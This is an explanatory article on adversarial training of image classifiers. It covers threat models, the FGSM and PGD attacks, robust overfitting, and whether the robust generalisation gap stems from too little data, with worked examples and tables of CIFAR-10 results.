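# Regional adversarial training and the robust generalisation gap

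## What are adversarial training and the robust generalisation gap?

Adversarial training teaches a classifier to keep giving the right answer when someone slightly alters its input to fool it. Most work on it concerns neural networks that classify images. During training, an attack algorithm perturbs each image to make the network misclassify it, and the network learns from the perturbed image instead of the original. Networks trained this way resist attacks far better on their training images than on new ones, and researchers call this difference the robust generalisation gap.

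One proposed remedy is to change which perturbed images the network is trained on. For each training image, the usual method takes the single most damaging perturbation the attack can find. Region-based methods take several perturbations from the area around the image. Song, Fan and colleagues (2021) introduced one such method, Regional Adversarial Training (RAT), in *Regional Adversarial Training for Better Robust Generalization*. They attribute the gap partly to the usual method's reliance on a single perturbation per image.

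### Adversarial examples and the threat model

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) introduced the name "adversarial examples" for images that a network misclassifies after a change too small for a person to notice. Szegedy and colleagues describe these images as lying in low-probability pockets that random sampling around an image seldom reaches, so an attacker has to search for them with an optimiser.

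The threat model defines what counts as a "small" change by stating what the attacker may do. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) assume an attacker with complete access to the network, including its weights, and list three common ways to measure the size of a change. L0 distance counts the altered pixels, L2 distance is ordinary straight-line distance, and L∞ distance is the largest change to any one value. They add that none of these matches human perception perfectly.

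Work on region-based training mostly uses the L∞ norm. The attacker may then pick any point in the ε-ball, the set of all inputs x′ whose values each lie within ε of the corresponding value in the clean image x. This set is a box with one dimension for each value in the image. Pixel values must also stay between 0 and 1, and the survey *Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) includes this limit in its definition. The most common setting for CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour photographs in ten classes, is ε = 8/255. Image files store brightness in 256 levels, so the attacker may shift each of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 values by up to 8 levels.

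A classifier's clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test images it classifies correctly. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) gives the strict definition of robust accuracy as the share of test images for which no perturbation anywhere in the ε-ball produces a wrong answer.

Nobody can search the whole box, so researchers run one or more attacks and count the images that the model still classifies correctly. Salvatore and colleagues point out that this figure is only an upper bound, because a better attack might make the model misclassify some of those images. A robust accuracy therefore means little unless the reader knows which attack was used. The common choice today is AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. Robust error is 100% minus robust accuracy.

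### Labels and loss

For each image, the network computes one raw score per class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 100%. Training compares these probabilities with a label, usually measuring the mismatch with the cross-entropy loss. A one-hot label puts 100% on the true class, and the loss is then minus the logarithm of the probability the network gives that class.

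*Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (2015) explains why training on one-hot labels may cause a network to overfit. The loss keeps falling as the true class's logit pulls away from the rest, without ever reaching its minimum, so training keeps pushing the network to be more confident. The paper proposes label smoothing, which takes a small share of the label and spreads it evenly over all K classes. With ten classes and a share of 10%, the true class gets 91% and each of the others 1%. Song and colleagues write this as a share β for the true class, with 1 − β divided equally among the other classes, so β = 0.91 gives the same label.

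Standard adversarial training gives a perturbed image the one-hot label of the clean image, wherever the perturbed image lies in the ε-ball. RAT differs here too, because it smooths labels by different amounts for different points.

### The min-max objective

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, cast adversarial training as one optimisation problem with another nested inside it, a form that they trace back to the statistician Abraham Wald. For a training set of n images it reads:

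$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{x_i' \in B(x_i,\varepsilon)} L\big(f_\theta(x_i'),\, y_i\big)$$

Here xᵢ is the i-th clean image, yᵢ is its label, and xᵢ′ is a perturbed version of the image inside B(xᵢ, ε), the ε-ball around xᵢ. The network's weights are θ, f_θ is the function it computes with them, and L is the loss. In the inner maximisation, the attacker holds the weights fixed and finds the perturbed image with the highest loss. In the outer minimisation, the trainer adjusts the weights to reduce the average of these highest losses.

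### A linear example

For a linear classifier, we can solve the attacker's problem by hand. Suppose the classifier has three inputs, weights w = (2, −1, 0.5) and a constant b = −0.6. It computes the score w·x + b and outputs +1 if the score is positive and −1 otherwise. The clean input x = (0.6, 0.4, 0.2), with true label y = +1, has a score of 1.2 − 0.4 + 0.1 − 0.6 = 0.3, so the classifier labels it correctly. The margin is the label times the score, which is also 0.3.

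With ε = 0.1, the attacker can change each coordinate of the input by up to 0.1. The two-class version of cross-entropy is log(1 + e^(−margin)), and its gradient with respect to the input is a positive number (here about 0.43) times −w, or roughly (−0.85, 0.43, −0.21). Only the signs matter under an L∞ limit, because the attacker can move every coordinate by the full 0.1 whatever the size of its gradient. The signs are (−1, +1, −1), which gives the perturbed input x′ = (0.5, 0.5, 0.1). Its score is 1.0 − 0.5 + 0.05 − 0.6 = −0.05, so the margin is now negative and the classifier is wrong.

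*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives the general rule that the worst perturbation lowers the margin by ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. In the example, the margin falls by 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.35, from 0.3 to −0.05 as before. The classification would have stayed correct for any ε below 0.3/3.5, or about 0.086.

The change in the score grows with the number of inputs. If the weights have average size m and there are n inputs, the score moves by εmn. With 3,072 inputs and ε = 8/255, changes too small to see move the score by about 96m.

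Random perturbations are far less effective than adversarial ones. The box in the example has eight corners, and only one of them flips the answer. Reversing the change to the third input, which has the smallest weight, is enough to keep the margin positive, at 0.05. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that noise with zero mean shifts the score by zero on average, so training on it is a very inefficient defence. Region-based training therefore has to aim its samples somehow rather than scatter them through the ε-ball.

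### FGSM, PGD and CW

The hand calculation above is an attack that Goodfellow and colleagues named the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It computes the gradient of the loss once, at the clean image, then moves every value by ε in the direction of its gradient's sign. This gives the exact worst case for the linear classifier, but only an approximation for a deep network, because the gradient changes as the image changes.

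Projected gradient descent (PGD) deals with that by taking many small steps and recomputing the gradient at each one:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{B(x,\varepsilon)}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{x^t} L(f_\theta(x^{t}), y)\big)\Big)$$

The image after t steps is xᵗ, and the attack usually starts from a random point x⁰ in the ε-ball. ∇ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, sign keeps only the direction of each entry, and α is the step size. The projection Π brings the result back into the ball, which under an L∞ limit means clipping any value that differs from the original by more than ε. (The method is called "descent" although it increases the loss, because it descends on the negative of the loss.) For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues train with seven steps of 2/255 inside a ball of 8/255. Seven such steps can move a value by up to 14/255, so without clipping it could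 leave the ball.

The Carlini–Wagner (CW) attack uses a loss based on the margin between logits instead of the cross-entropy. It searches for a small perturbation that raises a wrong class's logit above all the others, by a chosen amount κ if the attacker wants a confident mistake. Mądry and colleagues optimise this loss with PGD, which keeps the perturbation within the ε-ball.

Once PGD has produced a perturbed image, the trainer treats that image as fixed, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, and takes an ordinary training step. The justification is Danskin's theorem, which requires a smooth function and the true maximum. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks are not quite smooth and that PGD finds only an approximate maximum, but they use the gradient anyway.

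### Three shortfalls that are easy to confuse

Mądry and colleagues stress that the min-max objective comes with a guarantee. If the worst loss in an image's ε-ball is small enough, no permitted attack can fool the network on that image. But the objective sums the loss only over training images, PGD may miss the true maximum, and the ball contains only one kind of perturbation up to a fixed size. Robustness can fall short for any of these reasons, and it can also decline as training continues.

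The robust generalisation gap is robust accuracy on the training set minus robust accuracy on the test set. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (2026) states the same idea in terms of loss. Training minimises the empirical robust risk, which is the average worst-case loss over the training examples. This aims to also lower the population robust risk, which is the average worst-case loss over all the inputs the network might receive.

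After a certain point in adversarial training, further training keeps lowering the robust loss on training data but raises it on test data. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) named this pattern robust overfitting in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*. Because of it, the best checkpoint (a copy of the network saved during training) comes well before the end, and the last checkpoint does worse on test data. This shortfall is measured between two checkpoints on the same test images, so it differs from the robust generalisation gap, which is measured between training and test images at a single checkpoint.

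Papers do not always keep these apart. *Robust Alignment* (2026) puts both into one definition, describing robust overfitting as a sharp drop in robustness that leaves a significant gap between training and test data. *Does Order Matter* (2026) treats them as separate though closely related problems, which is the safer usage. Some invented figures show why:

| Invented checkpoint | Robust accuracy, training images | Robust accuracy, test images | Gap |
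|---|---|---|---|
| Method A, midway | 60% | 52% | 8 points |
| Method A, last | 85% | 46% | 39 points |
| Method B, last | 50% | 46% | 4 points |

Robust overfitting lowers method A's robust test accuracy by 6 points, from 52% to 46%. Its gap grows by 31 points, mostly because its results on the training images improve, which is not harmful in itself. Method B ends with a tiny gap because it fits its training data less well, and it is no more robust on new images than method A. A smaller gap is therefore an improvement only if robust test accuracy also rises, or at least the best checkpoint does not get worse.

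*Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning* (Dong, Deng and colleagues, 2020) separates two cases in which a network faces something other than the attack used in training. One is an unseen attack, which uses a different search method under the same threat model. For example, a network trained against PGD might face CW in the same ε-ball. If training had solved the inner maximisation, and the solution held on new images, the choice of attack would make no difference. A network that resists PGD but fails against another attack in the same ball was therefore never robust there. It may have overfitted to the pattern of one attack, or it may suffer from gradient masking, where misleading gradients send the attack in the wrong direction.

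The min-max objective gives no guarantee against an unseen threat model, which permits a different set of perturbations. Suppose a network has trained against L∞ changes of up to 8/255 and the attacker switches to L2 changes of length up to 128/255. The attacker can now shift a single value by 128 levels, where the old limit was 8. Conversely, a corner of the old L∞ ball lies at an L2 distance of about 1.74 from the clean image, more than three times the new limit, so neither set of perturbations contains the other. According to *Generalist++* (2025), the usual remedies vary the type of distance during training.

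### What region-based training is meant to reduce

Regional adversarial training most directly targets unseen attacks under the same threat model. Dong and colleagues propose ADT, which learns a distribution of perturbations for each image. They argue that adversarial examples from many different attacks probably lie where this distribution has most of its probability, so low loss across it should protect against all of those attacks. They explicitly leave other threat models aside.

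Song and colleagues argue that training on one worst point per image raises the risk of robust overfitting and ties the network to one attack with one group of settings. They expect more varied perturbed points to narrow the gap between training and test data as well. This last claim needs the most evidence. Drawing ten perturbations around a training image instead of one gives the network more information about that image's surroundings, but it adds no new images, and the robust generalisation gap concerns performance on new images.

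## How much robust accuracy is lost by training for too long?

Rice and colleagues found that longer adversarial training can lower a network's robust accuracy. On CIFAR-10, their network's robust test error fell to 43.2% partway through training and then rose to 51.4% by the end, a loss of 8.2 points of robust accuracy with the same data, network and attack throughout. In ordinary image classification, by contrast, people usually train a network for as long as they can, because its error on new images tends to keep falling even after it has fitted the training set.

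### The original experiments

Rice and colleagues used four datasets: SVHN (photographs of house numbers), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 10 and 100 classes), and ImageNet (larger photographs in 1,000 classes). On the first three, they ran PGD training with ten steps of 2/255 in an L∞ ball of radius ε = 8/255, and attacked the test images in the same way. Their default network was PreActResNet-18, which is fairly small. For the main CIFAR-10 experiment, they used the much larger Wide ResNet-28-10 to allow comparison with earlier work. For ImageNet, they continued training robust models that another group had released, with ε = 4/255.

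| Dataset (L∞ attack) | Lowest robust test error | Robust test error at the end | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 39.0% | 45.6% | 6.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 43.2% | 51.4% | 8.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 71.9% | 78.6% | 6.7 |
| ImageNet | 62.7% | 85.5% | 22.8 |

End-of-training figures are averages over the last five epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training set). Under an L2 limit, robust accuracy fell by less on the first three datasets (1.2, 2.7 and 5.7 points), but it fell by 31.8 points on ImageNet.

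The clean error on CIFAR-10 fell slightly over the same period, from 13.9% to 13.4%, so anyone tracking only clean error would have thought training was going well.

The ImageNet losses are the largest but also the least certain. Robust error on ImageNet had a standard deviation of 8.9 points over the last five epochs, compared with 0.4 on CIFAR-10. Clean error also rose, from 37.0% to 50.5%, so the ImageNet models were getting worse in general, not only under attack.

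### The first drop in the learning rate

The learning rate sets the size of each weight update. Rice and colleagues start at 0.1 on CIFAR-10 and divide the rate by ten at epoch 100 and again at epoch 150. Robust test error falls sharply just after the first drop, then rises for much of the remaining training. Later work reproduces this timing. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) shows a ResNet-18's robust accuracy spiking and then declining after epoch 100, and Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, found their most robust checkpoint at epoch 108 of 200.

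Robust overfitting does not require a sudden drop in the learning rate. Rice and colleagues also found it under four smoother schedules: many small steps, a straight-line decrease, a cosine curve, and a cycle that rises to a peak and returns to zero. The best checkpoints under these schedules were worse than the best one under the abrupt schedule, so the brief improvement that follows an abrupt drop was lost.

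Training on SVHN started at a learning rate of 0.01, and robust overfitting began before any drop in the rate (after only nine epochs under the L2 limit). Rice and colleagues suggest that overfitting sets in once the rate is below some threshold, and that SVHN training started below it. If so, the drop at epoch 100 matters because it takes the rate below the threshold.

### Early stopping and the comparison with TRADES

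The obvious remedy is to keep the best checkpoint instead of the last one. Choosing it by test error, however, makes the result look better than it is, because the test images then influence which network gets reported. Rice and colleagues instead held out 1,000 CIFAR-10 training images and chose the PreActResNet-18 checkpoint with the lowest robust error on those. Its robust test error was 46.9%, compared with 46.7% for the checkpoint chosen on the test set, so a small held-out set is enough to get nearly all of the benefit of keeping the best checkpoint.

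TRADES, a 2019 method that balances clean accuracy against robust accuracy, had a reported robust error of 43.4% on CIFAR-10, which many saw as a substantial advance on plain PGD training. Much of this apparent advance came from comparing TRADES stopped early with PGD training run to the end. When Rice and colleagues ran TRADES to the end, its robust error rose from 44.1% at its best checkpoint to 50.6%. The best checkpoint from plain PGD training had a robust error of 42.3%, with the same architecture and the same 20-step attack as the TRADES paper.

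This does not mean that plain PGD training is better than TRADES. Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* that the TRADES code already stops one epoch after its first learning-rate drop. It also uses a different weight decay (a constant pull of the weights towards zero) and a different starting point for PGD, among other differences. They found that such differences can shift robust accuracy by about 5 points, far more than the 1.1 points between 43.4% and 42.3%. When they retrained TRADES with better settings, it set a new record against AutoAttack.

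A fair test of a region-based method therefore needs a PGD baseline trained with early stopping and the same training settings. An improvement of two or three points over a number copied from another paper could easily come from a difference in weight decay.

### Remedies that did not beat early stopping

Rice and colleagues also tried standard remedies for overfitting on CIFAR-10, tuning each one. Weight penalties add a term to the loss that grows with the absolute values (L1) or squares (L2) of the weights. Cutout blanks out a square patch of each training image. Mixup trains on blends of two images, with the labels blended in the same proportion.

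| Method (PreActResNet-18) | Lowest robust test error | Robust test error at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping on held-out images | 46.7% | 46.9% (chosen checkpoint) |
| L1 penalty | 48.6% | 53.0% |
| L2 penalty | 46.4% | 55.2% |
| Cutout | 46.7% | 48.8% |
| Mixup | 46.3% | 49.1% |
| Extra unlabelled images | 40.2% | 47.1% |

(The paper's appendix gives 51.4% as the final error for the L2 penalty, but the rise of 8.8 points listed beside it only fits 55.2%.)

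None of the penalties or image alterations ended training with an error below 46.9%. Combining them with early stopping hardly helped either. The lowest error, 46.3% with mixup, was only 0.4 points lower than with early stopping alone. Rice and colleagues could remove the overfitting completely with a strong enough weight penalty, but the network then fitted even its training images poorly, like the invented method B above.

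Extra data was the exception. When Rice and colleagues added images from a pool of 500,000 that an ordinary classifier had labelled, the lowest robust error fell to 40.2%. The final error was 47.1%, but robust test error had fluctuated within a range of almost 10 points from epoch to epoch without rising steadily, so the higher final figure does not indicate severe overfitting. Choosing a good checkpoint still mattered because the last one could have a high error by chance.

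### Wider networks help, longer training hurts

Machine-learning researchers often treat enlarging a network and training it for longer as two ways of making a model more complex. As complexity grows, the test error of ordinary networks can fall, rise, and then fall again, a pattern called "double descent". This pattern is a common argument for using very large models, and it seems to conflict with robust overfitting.

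Rice and colleagues trained 28-layer Wide ResNets of many widths and found double descent as the networks got wider. Doubling the width factor from 10 to 20 lowered the best robust error from 43.2% to 41.8% and the final error from 51.4% to 48.8%. But every network still got worse after its best checkpoint. The width-20 network's robust error rose by 7.0 points, ending 5.6 points above the width-10 network's best.

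Width evidently determines which functions the network can represent, while training time determines how closely it fits the training images. At every width, the most robust checkpoint fitted the training images less closely than the final one. A wider network reaches higher peak robustness, but it also loses robustness with further training. The experiments separate the two effects but don't explain why a closer fit would harm robustness.

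### Catastrophic overfitting is a different failure

Running PGD at every update takes a lot of computation, so some methods train on single-step FGSM instead. These methods can fail much more suddenly. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) trained a ResNet-18 with FGSM on CIFAR-10, and its robust accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% within one epoch. More frequent checkpoints showed that the collapse took only about 75 batches. Across three runs, it happened between epochs 19 and 21.

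During the collapse the network continued to resist FGSM, and its clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. Pan measured the cosine between the FGSM and PGD perturbations, which is 1 when their directions agree and 0 when they are unrelated, and found that it fell from 0.82 to 0.00. By then FGSM was pushing images in harmless directions, so the network was in effect training on clean images. This is gradient masking, and it made the results of other weak attacks misleading too. Robust accuracy was 86% under three-step PGD while ten-step PGD was defeating the network.

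Rice and colleagues give a practical way to tell the two kinds of overfitting apart. A stronger attack on the training images reveals catastrophic overfitting, because the network is no longer robust even on those images. Robust overfitting shows up only on held-out images, because robust accuracy on the training images keeps improving. One-step training can suffer from either. Rice and colleagues' network eventually overfitted catastrophically when trained with FGSM steps of 10/255. With steps of 7/255 it did not, but its robust test error still rose from 53.7% to 59.8%.

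The remedies differ too. *SORA* (2026) sorts remedies for catastrophic overfitting into groups such as random starting points and adaptive step sizes, which change how the attack works. Pan instead resets the weights to their running average whenever robust accuracy on held-out images drops sharply. Half of the CIFAR-10 runs with Pan's own one-step method collapsed without resets, and none did with them. Resetting did not work for plain FGSM training, where the average eventually drifts as well.

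### When the effect is strong and when it is weak

In CIFAR-10 experiments, Wei and colleagues found that robust overfitting is slight at ε = 2/255 and becomes more severe up to 8/255, where robust accuracy fell from 47.8% at the best checkpoint to 42.5% at the last, a drop of 5.3 points. The drop was smaller at 12/255 (38.7% to 34.1%, or 4.6 points) and at 16/255 (31.3% to 28.1%, or 3.2 points). However, peak accuracy was also lower at these larger values, and the drop stayed between 10% and 12% of the peak at all three. Whether a very large ε relieves overfitting therefore depends partly on whether the drop is measured in points or as a share of the peak.

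The optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates, can matter just as much. In *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained several networks on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs with an L∞ limit of 8/255. They compared stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual choice, with alternatives including Muon, which makes updates more equal in size across directions, and SAM, which favours weights whose loss stays low when they change slightly. In the table, WRN-34-10 is a Wide ResNet and ViT-B is a vision transformer, a newer type of network.

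| Network and optimiser | Robust accuracy, best checkpoint | Robust accuracy, last checkpoint | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18, SGD | 45.8% | 41.7% | −4.1 |
| PreActResNet-18, Muon | 43.9% | 43.7% | −0.2 |
| WRN-34-10, SGD | 44.1% | 37.2% | −6.9 |
| WRN-34-10, Muon | 46.7% | 43.8% | −2.9 |
| WRN-34-10, SAM | 46.1% | 46.2% | +0.1 |
| ViT-B, SGD | 31.0% | 26.2% | −4.8 |
| ViT-B, Muon | 30.4% | 19.9% | −10.4 |
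| ViT-B, SAM | 28.1% | 28.5% | +0.4 |

SAM avoids the decline on both networks shown, although on ViT-B its peak is about 3 points below SGD's. Muon helps on the two convolutional networks but does badly on the transformer. The largest fall with SGD was on ImageNet, where the accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained against both L∞ and L1 perturbations dropped from 22.2% to 8.4% under the L∞ attack. Yan and colleagues still recommend early stopping for both SGD and Muon.

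Labels also strongly affect how much robust accuracy is lost. In adversarial distillation, a student network learns from a robust teacher's class probabilities instead of from one-hot labels alone. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (Lee and Chung, 2026) tested five such methods with two teachers. Robust accuracy fell by an average of 7.2 points from its peak to the end of training when the teacher was confident about the hardest training images, but by only 0.5 points when it was uncertain about them. RAT also softens its labels, so if it reduces robust overfitting, the labels may explain some of the reduction that the RAT paper attributes to the sampled region.

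Current recipes that use only the original training images and ordinary settings still clearly lose robust accuracy when training runs too long. The leading recipe for robust image classifiers mostly avoids this loss by adding large numbers of images generated by a diffusion model. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) call this arguably the most effective remedy so far in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023), robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by 9.2 points without generated images and by 0.2 points with 500,000 of them.

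## Is the gap caused by too little data?

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, which is plenty for ordinary training but may be too few for adversarial training. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) argued this in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, using a theorem and experiments. They trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 against PGD until it classified almost all the training images correctly, even under attack. Its robust accuracy was only 47% on test images, about 50 points lower than on training images. Its clean test accuracy was about 87%, so it failed mostly on attacked images. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the same procedure reached about 90% robust test accuracy with only a small gap.

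### One sample for clean accuracy, several for robust accuracy

The theorem is about an artificial problem with two classes, +1 and −1, each a cloud of points in d dimensions. One cloud is centred at an unknown vector μ and the other at −μ, and every coordinate has independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. Schmidt and colleagues give μ a length of √d, so a typical coordinate has size 1. They let σ grow with the dimension, up to a constant times d^(1/4).

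A CIFAR-10 image has d = 3,072, so √d is about 55.4 and d^(1/4) is about 7.4. Suppose every coordinate of μ is +1 or −1, and σ = 4. A single coordinate then predicts the class poorly, because the noise is four times the size of the signal.

The learner multiplies each training point by its label, so that all the points scatter around μ, and uses their average w as the weights of a linear classifier. With one training point, w is μ plus noise. The margin on a new point averages 3,072, because each coordinate contributes 1 on average. Its standard deviation is only about 940, because errors in different coordinates largely cancel. The average margin is more than three standard deviations above zero, so one training point is enough to bring the clean error below 0.1%.

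An attacker lowers the margin by ε‖w‖₁, as in the earlier three-input example. The errors in w do not cancel in ‖w‖₁, because it adds up absolute values. Each coordinate of w should have size 1, but noise raises the average size to about 3.3, so ‖w‖₁ is about 10,100. With ε = 0.5, the margin falls by about 5,050 and the classifier gets 98% of attacked points wrong. With the ideal weights, w = μ, the margin would fall by only 1,536 and the classifier would stay robust.

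Averaging n training points divides the noise in w by √n:

| Training points | Average size of a coordinate of w | Robust error at ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 | 98% |
| 4 | 1.8 | 26% |
| 8 | 1.4 | 1% |
| 16 | 1.2 | below 0.01% |

The square root of the dimension comes from the same calculation. While noise dominates, ‖w‖₁ is about 0.8σd/√n. The attack reduces the margin by ε times that, so the classifier remains robust only if this reduction is less than the average margin, d. This requires n to exceed about 0.64ε²σ². Since σ² may be as large as a constant times √d, the number of samples needed grows like ε²√d.

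### Why no other algorithm does much better

The argument so far shows only that one simple algorithm needs more samples. Schmidt and colleagues prove that every algorithm does, including those that produce non-linear classifiers. In their proof, they draw μ itself at random.

1. After n samples, the learner's best estimate of μ is the average above multiplied by n/(σ² + n). Call this estimate m.
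2. As far as the learner can tell, a new +1 point comes from a Gaussian cloud around m, and a new −1 point from an identical cloud around −m.
3. The attacker subtracts m from every +1 point and adds it to every −1 point. Both clouds now sit at zero, so no classifier can do better than guess.
4. The threat model allows this shift if no coordinate of m is larger than ε. The coordinates have a standard deviation of √(n/(σ² + n)), which is small when n is far below σ². The largest of d coordinates is bigger by a factor of about √(2 log d), which is why a logarithm appears in the result.

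The attacker needs only one perturbation per class and doesn't have to know the classifier. Together, the two halves of the theorem bound the number of samples needed:

$$\frac{c}{\log d}\ \le\ \frac{n}{\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}}\ \le\ c'$$

where c and c′ are constants. For d = 3,072, √d is 55.4 and log d is 8.0.

The theorem establishes how the number of samples needed for robust training grows with dimension, but not how many images a real dataset needs. It therefore does not show that robust training on CIFAR-10 needs 55 times as many images. With the constants from the proof, σ = d^(1/4) and ε = 0.25, the lower bound is about 0.05 samples, which any dataset satisfies. This bound reaches one sample only at nearly four million dimensions. The upper bound, which assumes much less noise, is 222 samples at the same ε.

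The number of samples needed for robustness also depends heavily on the kind of data. In a second model, every coordinate is exactly +1 or −1 and agrees with a class pattern slightly more often than not. Linear classifiers still need roughly √d samples. But a classifier that first rounds each coordinate to the nearer of +1 and −1 undoes any perturbation below 1, and it needs only one sample. MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white, and Schmidt and colleagues' MNIST networks needed far fewer images to become robust when they included a similar thresholding step. On CIFAR-10, the same step made no significant difference.

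They also trained networks on subsets of three datasets. Reaching a given robust accuracy took many more images than reaching the same clean accuracy. The difference was clearest on SVHN, which has more than 600,000 training images. Clean accuracy there levelled off with far fewer images than robust accuracy did.

Schmidt and colleagues note that the Gaussian bound might not hold for real images if the images are less noisy than the model assumes, or if the algorithm has prior knowledge of which class centres are likely. The second possibility matters for generated images.

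### Rademacher complexity and the law of robustness

Other theorists have used Rademacher complexity to bound the gap from above. To measure the complexity of a class of functions, they assign +1 or −1 to each training image by coin flip and find the function in the class whose losses best match these signs. The complexity is the average quality of that match over many rounds of flips. A class that can match noise can also fit accidents of the training set. The standard theorem limits the gap to twice the complexity plus a term that shrinks like 1/√n. For adversarial training, the worst loss in the ε-ball takes the place of the ordinary loss.

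Chu (2026), in *Concave Certificates*, summarises earlier results on this adversarial version. For linear classifiers, the attack adds complexity in proportion to the size of the weights, in line with the lost margin of ε‖w‖₁. For deep networks, the earlier bounds also grow with the depth and width of the network and the spread of the data. Chu proves a bound without these three dependencies, and in experiments the extra complexity did not grow sharply as networks got larger. However, this bound shrinks more slowly with data, at a rate of N^(−1/d) for N images in d dimensions, instead of 1/√N. For 50,000 images in 3,072 dimensions, N^(−1/d) is 0.996, so extra images would hardly change it. Since these are all upper bounds, a large value is not evidence that the gap itself is large.

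Another theoretical explanation is limited expressive power, meaning the range of functions that a network of a given size can compute. *Does Order Matter* cites a 2022 result of this kind. If the robust classifier is a much more complicated function than the accurate one, a network might be big enough to resist attacks on every training image but too small to resist them on all other images, a problem that more training images alone would not fix.

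The law of robustness also concerns network size. Bubeck and Sellke proved that, for certain data distributions, a network can smoothly fit noisy labels on n inputs of dimension d only if it has far more than n × d parameters. For CIFAR-10, n × d is about 154 million. A smooth fit here has a small Lipschitz constant L, which is the most the output can change per unit of change in the input. Yihan Wu and colleagues later dropped the assumption about the distribution and showed that L must grow at least as fast as n^(1/d).

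*Does Order Matter* connects this law to the robust generalisation gap, which Bubeck and Sellke had listed as an open problem. Suppose the labels contain noise with variance s², which nobody can predict on new data. A function that has partly memorised that noise has a clean training loss R̂ below s². If it is also smooth, an attack cannot raise its training loss by much, while its test loss stays at s² or above. With squared loss and L2 perturbations of length up to ε, this gives

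$$\text{gap}\ \ge\ s^2-\Big(\sqrt{\hat R}+L\varepsilon\Big)^2$$

For example, with s² = 0.25, R̂ = 0.01 and Lε = 0.1, the robust test loss exceeds the robust training loss by at least 0.21. Combining this lower bound on the gap with Rademacher bounds gives a minimum for L. Over all smooth functions, the minimum still grows like n^(1/d). Among functions with low loss, it also depends on the size of the perturbation.

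The link between the two subjects is real, but it is of little practical use yet. The result covers squared loss, not the cross-entropy loss that classifiers normally use, and has no accompanying experiments. For CIFAR-10, n^(1/d) is 1.004, and doubling the number of images would change it by about 0.02%.

### Sixteen points without any new images

If 50,000 images were simply too few, progress without extra data should have stalled. It did not. The best AutoAttack accuracies on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, with no extra data, rose steadily between 2018 and 2021:

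| Advance | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) |
|---|---|
| Original PGD training | 44.04% |
| Early stopping | 53.42% |
| Larger networks and better tuning | 57.20% |
| Augmentation with weight averaging | 60.07% |

Rice and colleagues found that data augmentation, which alters the training images to make them more varied, gave almost no benefit beyond early stopping. In *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness*, Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues got a different result by combining augmentation with weight averaging, which tests a running average of the network's weights instead of the latest weights.

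Their main experiments used WRN-28-10, a Wide ResNet with 36 million parameters. The usual augmentation, which shifts each image by a few pixels, raised robust accuracy from 42.27% to 53.66%. Adding weight averaging raised it to 54.44%. Replacing the shifts with CutMix, which pastes a patch of one image over another, gave 57.50% with averaging. Without averaging, though, CutMix had about the same peak accuracy as the shifts.

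Rebuffi and colleagues explain the combination of CutMix and weight averaging by comparing several snapshots of one network late in training. With CutMix, robust accuracy stays flat after the learning rate drops, so the snapshots are equally good. They also make different mistakes. Out of 10,000 test images, each snapshot got about 888 wrong that two others both got right. Averaging the weights works much like taking a vote among the snapshots' predictions. With ordinary shifts, the later snapshots are worse, so averaging over too many of them does harm.

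The method raises robust accuracy at every network size tested, from ResNet-18 (50.52% to 52.28%) to the 267-million-parameter WRN-70-16 (57.17% to 60.07%). On SVHN the gain was only half a percentage point. CutMix suits SVHN images badly because many contain several digits.

A rise of 16 points on a fixed set of photographs means that much of the early shortfall came from how people trained their networks and how large the networks were. But augmentation effectively enlarges a small dataset, and the 11 points gained by shifting images a few pixels suggest that the training data had far too little variety.

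### Pseudo-labelled and generated images

The direct test is to add training images. Rebuffi and colleagues trained a WRN-28-10 with 500,000 extra pseudo-labelled photographs (labelled by an ordinary classifier, as in Rice and colleagues' experiment). The late fall in robust accuracy disappeared.

Since 2021, most of the progress has come from images made by diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into realistic pictures. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares its results with earlier ones. The table adds the best result without generated images and takes the accuracy of WRN-94-16 from the paper's discussion. ViT-L/2 is a large vision transformer.

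| Network | Parameters | Generated images | Epochs | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-70-16 | 267M | none | 400 | 87.25% | 60.07% |
| WRN-70-16 | 267M | 1M | 800 | 88.54% | 64.20% |
| WRN-70-16 | 267M | 100M | 2,000 | 88.74% | 66.11% |
| WRN-70-16 | 267M | 50M, better generator | 2,000 | 93.25% | 70.69% |
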